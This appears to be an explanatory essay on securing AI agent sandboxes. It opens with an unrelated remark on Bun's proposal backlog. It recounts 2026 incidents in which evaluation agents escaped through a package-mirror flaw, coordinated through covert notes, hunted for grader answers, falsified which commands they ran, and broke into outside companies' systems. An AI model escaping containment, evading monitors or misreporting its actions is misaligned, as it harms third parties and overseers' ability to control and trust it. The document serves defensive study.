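Later proposed changes to Bun have piled up faster than its developers have dealt with them. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's coding bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later put the total from all contributors above 5,000. Both writers are critical of the project. Some of the open proposals may be duplicates that nobody needs to read, so the counts don't show how much work it would take to clear the backlog.

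Checking is hardest when people need to know that something is absent, or when a mistake would take years to appear. A few tests can show that the payroll repair fixes the known fault, but not that it does nothing else. If an agent recommends a ten-year pension strategy, the company can check the arithmetic but can't wait ten years to decide whether to adopt it.

The company can often make checking easier by asking for a smaller result. Finding the payroll fault might take the agent three days of experiments, but if the repair changes only 40 lines, a programmer can read them in a few minutes.

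## How sandboxes failed in 2026

An output gate protects the company only if nothing leaves the sandbox by another route. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training got out by routes nobody had meant to leave open, and some broke into other organisations' computers. The companies later published which protections had failed and how long it took anyone to notice.

### A flaw in a service the sandbox allowed

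OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with a shell, Python, a browser and tools for installing packages, and controlled network access separately. The containers were supposed to get packages only from mirrors inside OpenAI's network, one of which ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Some jobs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI meant this setup to let agents install what they needed while blocking forbidden destinations and keeping traffic traceable to the agent responsible.

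Many of OpenAI's containers shared an Artifactory login, which was enough for agents to leave one another notes. Like many package mirrors, Artifactory could also fetch material from outside, so it was part of the sandbox boundary.

The warning signs began two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from one another's notes. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation. They could see that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call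 staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory fail on 4 July. When staff then discovered that agents had taken it over, they rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws they had found. But the people leading the incident response did not yet understand what the notes meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet again. Agents were soon exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

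While the notes and the open route still existed, OpenAI was training the model that later carried out most of the attack. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the notes but could not remove what the model had learned. A developer that resets a sandbox after a breach may therefore also have to return to an earlier version of the model.

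OpenAI's network controls worked for a while. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their containers. When one of them tried to reach the internet from there, the controls blocked the connection. That agent got out only by going through Artifactory.

### What the agents were after

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

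Accounts of the agents' motive differ. OpenAI reports that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret answers. They did not submit these answers because they believed the grader would check their logs and reject anything obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the logs, so the answers would have received full marks.

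This case complicates the advice to hide scoring code. Hiding it gave agents a reason to search for the grader's rules, and the sandbox did not confine their search.

The agents also did things together that they probably could not have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, often after another agent had recruited them. A security test that runs one agent at a time would miss this kind of cooperation.

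In at least 96 of about 1,300 logs, agents had made it appear that they ran one command when they had run another. The cases Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests, but more careful deception would have been harder to spot. OpenAI stated that the attempts it saw left its own logs intact. Both accounts can be true if an agent tampered with a tool and the logs accurately recorded the tool's false output. That would still break the guarantee that the agent cannot falsify what its overseers observe.

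The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### Late detection and the repairs

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. The company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked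 Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's tools raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. This was eleven days after the agents had regained internet access and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Staff did not connect the alert with Hugging Face until 20 July.

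The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from a container to its host machine. Agents built on a different model had also regained administrator rights, using a key that earlier agents had left in the Artifactory cache and that the system had failed to clear between runs.

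On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI began rebuilding the affected machines, required a microVM for every job in this research environment, initially blocked all outgoing traffic, and removed Artifactory from the environment. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model most responsible.

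Its longer-term plan, published in August, tries to make sure that no single failure opens a route out:

- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster.
- A service that agents have taken over cannot change its own network limits or create new connections.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces every supporting service that agents can still reach.
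- OpenAI uses its own models to attack the research environment regularly and look for new weaknesses.
- Automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of agents in training and evaluation, and alert staff.

OpenAI judges in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already received an alert in June and let the run continue, so the fix also depends on how staff respond to alerts.

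### A connection that nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Their task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret, and the instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the evaluations, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The machines had a live internet connection, so the models could reach real systems without escaping.

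Each of the three models behaved differently:

- The fictional target in one evaluation shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
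- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found the three incidents, and it told the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

The first review was incomplete because its automated search in July missed a group of logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

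Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, given in July, that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. That explanation relied on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later reran the models from points within the original logs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

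Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, but also thinks the setup contributed. A false statement that there was no internet gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence of real harm. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's reasoning. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

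Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Before the first run, a simple script standing in for the model could have exposed the fault by trying to contact one outside address. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

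All four incidents occurred in evaluations from the same company, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The Next Web had earlier linked breaches at three laboratories to one vendor. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a commentary by a security company employee, says OpenAI also disclosed cases in outside testing environments. Google and Meta have reported agents going rogue as well, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

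### Internet access used beyond its purpose

A sandbox can also work as configured while the agent misuses the access it allows. On 4 August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs with live internet access. Anthropic confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in these tests, that AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and that it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

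Ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, included an unsanctioned action. That rate doesn't apply to products people use, because these agents had tasks that reward breaking into systems, and the filters that normally block such work were off. But deployed agents complete far more jobs. At a rate a thousand times lower, a million jobs would still include about 80 with an unsanctioned action.

OpenAI had a similar problem in May with its web cache, separate from the Artifactory flaw. The cache was supposed to let agents read web pages, but it also let through requests that changed things on other sites. Agents using it found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository, and then set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

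Cutting off internet access would prevent this, but it would also rule out any test that needs the live internet. OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Jobs that need web pages can use only cached copies, unless OpenAI approves access to live pages case by case. Anthropic doesn't allow outside testers' runs to access the internet by default. If a test needs access, Anthropic first works out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

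### A channel the repairs had missed

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the controls on name lookups. OpenAI had strengthened its research environment after the July attack, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient. Repairs based mainly on the last breach can leave a well-known channel like this one open if nobody checks every kind of traffic.

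Detection was far quicker than in July. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives two and a half hours as the total. A lawsuit by the state of California alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected it. By Forkast's figures, a working shutdown would have cut the agent's running time after its escape by about 90%.

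The incident broke two guarantees, because the agent had contact outside the sandbox and people could not stop it promptly. OpenAI paused training for a second time. A pause prevents further escapes while engineers look for the gap, but it stops useful work, so a developer facing competitors may not want to pause often.

### Poor construction or capable agents?

These cases could mean that the sandboxes were badly built, or that capable agents will find a fault in any sandbox practical enough to use. Counting incidents won't settle the question, because nobody outside the companies knows how many there were. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested that claim, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Some events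 that people call a loss of control involve no escape. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them.

The Anthropic incidents are the best evidence that the sandboxes were poorly built. The connection was open, one simple test could have revealed it, and the models used basic techniques once outside. When Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox software, it found some faulty settings that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside resources. Much of the OpenAI case also suggests poor construction. Agents shared a login, staff let the June run continue, and a machine had a publicly known kernel flaw. The September gap was also in a channel that careful engineers know to check.

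The flaws in Artifactory support the more pessimistic reading. Agents found several unreported flaws in this widely used commercial product, and they regained internet access within two days of the rebuild. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls. The number of agents matters as well as their skill, and OpenAI's July evaluations launched tens of thousands. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable flaw, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would succeed is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can exchange messages, the one that succeeds can share the flaw with the rest.

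But none of these cases tested a sandbox built the way security engineers recommend, with a virtual machine for each job, no shared services and two independent network controls. OpenAI's report describes no agent breaking through a hypervisor, but this is only mildly reassuring, because agents that could get out through a package service had little reason to attack the hypervisor.

Faulty training environments may also make agents more likely to attack their sandboxes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which agents could cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models went as far. Protecting the grader therefore helps protect the sandbox as well as keeping scores accurate, because an agent rewarded for breaking rules in training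 is more likely to probe the sandbox for weaknesses.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested what Claude models do when they can get out of a sandbox. The models were given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. An agent that got out landed in a second, sealed sandbox. The Siren evaluation had more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, and some tasks were impossible without leaving. Recent models looked or reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. In 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, they misused what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 had done so in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%.

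Models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when a prompt described it and set out six rules. Giving the model a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox also helped, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). OpenAI similarly found, when it retested its models on ExploitGym, that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

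Siren's weaknesses were easy to find by design, so it doesn't show how secure a good sandbox is. Its rates also don't estimate behaviour in real use. Sonnet 5.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in 67% of scenarios, and Anthropic can't tell whether such suspicion made the models behave better. Kaviani expects that models will keep finding unknown flaws, and that whether they choose to use them will matter more and more. A sandbox is supposed to remove the need to verify an agent's motives, but if she is right, its security will again depend partly on them.

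Which reading matters more depends on who runs the sandbox. The payroll company runs one or two agents on a repair, and nobody has told them to break into anything. There, separate logins, up-to-date software and a test of every outgoing route would address most of the 2026 failures. A laboratory that trains thousands of agents to find security flaws should assume that one of them will find a flaw in the sandbox.

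## Testing, watching and repairing the sandbox

Before the payroll agent starts work, the company has to check whether the sandbox provides the guarantees its engineers wrote down. The company then has to keep checking, because an update or a new setting can break a guarantee.

### Turning a guarantee into a test

Suppose the company wants to confirm that the agent can contact only the package mirror and GitHub. An engineer writes a script that runs inside the sandbox with the agent's permissions and tries to send a message to a server the company has set up outside it. The script should fail to connect, and the server should receive nothing. The engineer should check both, because a script can report an error even though its message arrived.

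The server would also receive nothing if it were switched off, so the engineer runs the script once with the route open and confirms that the server records the message. Andronchik and Lokhmakov never count an inconclusive test as a pass in their comparison of sandbox products.

To test the file boundary, the engineer puts a decoy salary file outside the shared folder and has the script try to read it, both by name and through a link inside the folder. Anthropic warns that software must work out where such a link leads before it checks the path, or the link could open a file outside the permitted folder. To test a reset, the engineer has the script leave a file, a scheduled job and a changed setting, then checks whether any of them remain after the reset.

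The script should also run while the sandbox is starting up. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, commands in a project's settings file could run before Claude Code showed the prompt to trust the folder.

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the company should rerun every test after adding an allowlist entry, updating software or moving to another server, and keep the agent switched off until they all pass. Incidents are also a source of new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier evaluations had missed and that appeared only when staff used a model internally. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited use.

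### What the published protocols measure

The UK AI Security Institute's protocol helps evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs. It separately grades the tools a model can use, the protection of the host, and the model's contact with other systems over the network. Separate grades are useful because one evaluation may need live websites but no code execution, while another needs the reverse.

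A grade describes the isolation a setup should provide, not whether a particular installation provides it. The three categories also do not cover the grader, the logs or the means of stopping a run. The institute's evaluation software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The institute acknowledges that future agents might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, so Inspect needs testing as well.

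*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 ready-made checks for testing an installation on Linux. Nineteen test whether code in the sandbox can learn about the system, such as its users or the contents of its folders. Seventeen test whether it can find, change or take control of files. Eight test whether it can communicate with the outside, for example by email or cloud storage, and seven test whether it can do something disruptive, such as filling the disk. One of the communication checks is a name lookup, the kind of traffic OpenAI's controls missed in September.

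Some failed checks don't matter, since most programs need to know the time zone and the payroll agent has to write files. Working through the list makes engineers decide what each sandbox should allow. When Rabin and colleagues ran the checks on Dyff, an open-source system for testing AI models, the results mostly confirmed its settings. They also showed that code in the container could read some environment variables (settings that sometimes hold passwords), which prompted a review. But the checks only attempt known actions. They don't test for new flaws in a kernel or hypervisor, signals between agents, routes to a grader, or anything left after a reset.

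The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is mainly for comparing products. According to TechRadar, its seven layers are isolation of running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of risky actions, and logging. Each layer is rated for strength from 0 to 4. The table applies that scale to the payroll agent's network connection.

| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
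|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | the agent can contact any address |
| 1 | the program, if it cooperates | a setting asks programs to use the proxy |
| 2 | software that the agent can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | a firewall outside the sandbox |
| 3 | the kernel, through a rule that nobody can lift once it applies | a kernel rule blocks new connections |
| 4 | the absence of the resource | the microVM has no network card |

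The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. If a company combines several products, the taxonomy uses the best score at each layer.

These scores measure the type of enforcement, not its quality. A microVM would score 4 for isolating code even if it lacked a year of security fixes. Taking the best score can also mislead, because a second product may add a privileged helper program that weakens the first. The taxonomy includes a program for checking a running sandbox, but most of its 26 product scores come from documentation. In a TechRadar commentary, the chief executive of the software company Coder also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the logging score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person.

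### What a clean record proves

Suppose the company tests its sandbox 10,000 times without a failure. If each run independently has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

A sandbox with that failure rate would fail about 300 times in a million runs. The company would need about three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million. It may not need that much evidence for a single repair, but a developer who trains models over millions of runs would.

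The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and alike. Running one script 10,000 times on an unchanged sandbox mostly repeats a single test. An agent in training changes with each update, so its early runs are poor evidence about what it can do later.

Agents that share information can also fail together, because the first to find a flaw can tell the others. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 groups of 100 agents, and each group shares everything it learns. If sharing makes the agents in a group succeed or fail together, the company has only 100 independent trials. With no failures, the upper limit is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than if all 10,000 runs were independent.

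Tests that allow only one attempt can understate what a persistent attacker could do. In Anthropic's benchmark of planted instructions, for example, attacks succeeded at least 50 times as often when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Testers should therefore give attacking agents as much time and as many chances to learn from failure as the working agent will have.

### Agents that attack the sandbox on request

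Capable agents can search for flaws that no script anticipates. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company uses teams of its strongest models to continually try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries, and contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI's September training guidelines recommend using checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) as the attackers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for attacks on every service the model can access, such as a web cache.

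Some of these attacks succeeded. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents communicated through a covert channel, changing the data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products and added monitoring to spot agents that try to collaborate.

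These findings matter because OpenAI's report on the July attack had not described any agent breaking through a hypervisor. They don't show how often an agent would escape during ordinary training, since these agents were instructed to get out and had a lot of computing power. Fixing a flaw is the stronger of the two repairs because it closes that route, while monitoring the cache channel only makes it more likely that somebody notices agents using it.

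### When barriers fail together

A company that can't prove one barrier secure can add another. If each of two barriers fails in 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of attacks (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both. That cause occurs in 0.1% of attacks, and each barrier fails for its own reasons in another 0.9%. The chance that both fail is roughly:

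0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

The agent now gets through about eleven times as often. Adding a third barrier with the same shared weakness would only reduce the rate from about 0.108% to 0.100%. Keeping two barriers and halving the share of failures with a common cause would be much more effective, reducing the rate to about 0.06%.

A shared kernel can make two defenses fail together. In a container, the host's kernel limits both file and network access, so one kernel flaw can remove both limits. A shared credential creates the same risk. If one account can change both the proxy's allowlist and the cloud firewall, an agent that steals its password can open both. An administrator who manages both can also open them by mistake, for instance by misreading a request for internet access and adding the same exception to each.

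The company can look for shared causes by letting its testers take over one barrier. For example, it could give the test script full control of the proxy and check whether the firewall still blocks every forbidden address. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a design goal that this would test, that nobody should reach the internet without permission just by taking over one workload or supporting service.

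### Patching when models can find flaws

A sandbox becomes less secure as people and models discover flaws in its software. If serious flaws become known at a rate of *r* a year and the company takes *d* days to fix each one, it has on average *r* × *d* ÷ 365 known flaws open at any time. With 12 flaws a year and a delay of 44 days, the minimum that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found for one important fix, the average is about 1.4. With a two-day delay, it is 0.07. If models found flaws ten times as fast, the company would have to patch ten times as fast to keep the average the same.

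Sometimes a fix exists but users can't easily get it. While attacking its own sandboxes, OpenAI found that malicious data could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, to run code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the root cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. An agent that compared the old and new code might have noticed the flaw before most users could install a corrected release. Brotli is part of both Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and Envoy, a network proxy, so two barriers that use different products could have shared this flaw.

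Models can help with repairs too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses models to check code changes and to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said ChatGPT Work took about 15 minutes to find 13 security problems on his own website and another hour to deal with them. The repairs took about four times as long as the search, even though a personal website is far simpler than a training system.

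A patch is also a configuration change, so the payroll company should apply it to a copy of the sandbox, rerun the tests, and switch the agent to the copy. If no patch exists for a serious flaw, the company can remove the affected service or pause the agent.

### Records the agent cannot alter

An agent that takes over its machine can alter any log stored there. Software outside the sandbox should therefore write the log and immediately send each entry to separate storage. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Write-once storage also prevents staff from accidentally editing transcripts.

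Write-once storage can't preserve an action that nobody recorded. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. A company can find some missing log entries by comparing independent records, such as the proxy's list of connections and the host's count of bytes sent.

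Isolation can also interfere with ordinary security software, which can't inspect the inside of Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic advises anyone building something similar to plan early for questions about this from corporate security teams.

Running the security software inside the virtual machine would restore the detail, but an agent in control of the machine could feed it false information. The company can also record disk writes, network connections and processor use from outside the machine. These records would be much harder for the agent to falsify, but they reveal less about what it is trying to do. If staff have both kinds of record, they can investigate when the two conflict.

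A developer can also monitor the model itself, because the model runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's system starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token. They pass possible problems to other models, which examine its reasoning and actions and can investigate the full transcript. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored model. Its September guidelines advise hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, because training could otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but hides problems from monitors.

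OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the expanded system after that attack, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new case would be. The September escape was a new case. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the system raised it, but the run continued for more than two hours.

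### Who can stop a run

Under a rule OpenAI set in August 2026, it aims to issue an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI says they are "expected to pause" the activity, though SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required.

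The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and it then extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

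Under this rule, staff don't have to prove that an alert is real before they stop a run, which makes sense when a breach would cost far more than a pause. If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a $50 million breach, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds one in a thousand. But the two periods can add up to an hour. In that time, an agent leaking one bit per second could send out 3,600 bits, enough for 14 encryption keys.

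OpenAI later made stopping more automatic. The September guidelines call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This doesn't help if someone acknowledges the alert but makes the wrong decision. In November, OpenAI announced that a training job would stop automatically if monitoring detected that the model had reached the internet. It also said that research jobs would stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

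TechRadar's commentary recommends a system like that of American nuclear power, where automatic controls act first, operators on site act second, and a central body mainly audits them. The payroll company can use a simpler one. It can name one person on each shift who may cut the agent's network connection without asking a manager, and keep the switch on a separate machine. It should also rehearse a shutdown, from the first alert to stopping the last process, which could reveal a faulty automatic shutdown like the one in September.

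### A safety case for the payroll sandbox

A manager still has to decide whether all this evidence justifies starting the agent. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to advanced AI and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk.

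Suppose the payroll company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent contacts a forbidden destination during the repair. Its safety case could rest on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can contact only permitted destinations | 10,000 varied attempts with no failure, plus proof that the test detects an open route | a kind of traffic nobody tried |
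| One broken barrier doesn't open a route | tests in which the attacker controls one barrier | a shared kernel, credential or administrator |
| The sandbox holds no real salary records or lasting passwords | an inventory and a search of every file | data hidden in old versions or backups |
| Staff can stop a breach before it does serious harm | timed rehearsals and logs on another machine | an action that monitoring misses |
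| The evidence still applies | a record of the model, settings and patches in use | a new model, setting or known flaw |

For the first claim, 10,000 clean results would put the upper limit on the breach rate at 3 in 10,000, below the company's limit, if the attempts were independent and representative. That figure doesn't cover methods nobody tried, so the company needs the second and fourth claims to deal with an unexpected breach. The third limits how much such a breach could reveal. No simple calculation combines all five claims into one probability, so the manager has to use judgement.

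OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each level of AI capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run. IT之家 reports that the managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case and any incidents, including in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes protect against one overconfident manager, but not when the whole group is under pressure to continue. The guidelines also ask developers to track where they use a model's output, such as in training data or grading, so they can undo the effects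 if the model proves misaligned.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished system. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out later use. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development and that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

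Another danger is what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which the document just confirms a decision already made. They describe a published example that presents evidence for a claim of no new cyberattack risk but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. The payroll company would make the same mistake if it declared its sandbox secure and attached 10,000 clean test results without explaining which attacks the tests covered.

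Before the July attack, Greenblatt, who later helped investigate it, argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's concern is strongest when the people who want to run the agent also write the safety case. The company could ask a separate team to write a risk case, which argues that the sandbox is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, but as a replacement for safety cases rather than an addition to them.

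A sandbox also needs a security argument, which engineers have traditionally kept separate from the safety case. Many aircraft parts wear out at measurable rates, but an agent may search for a route its testers missed. The payroll company should therefore review its safety case whenever the agent gains new abilities, even if the sandbox has not changed.
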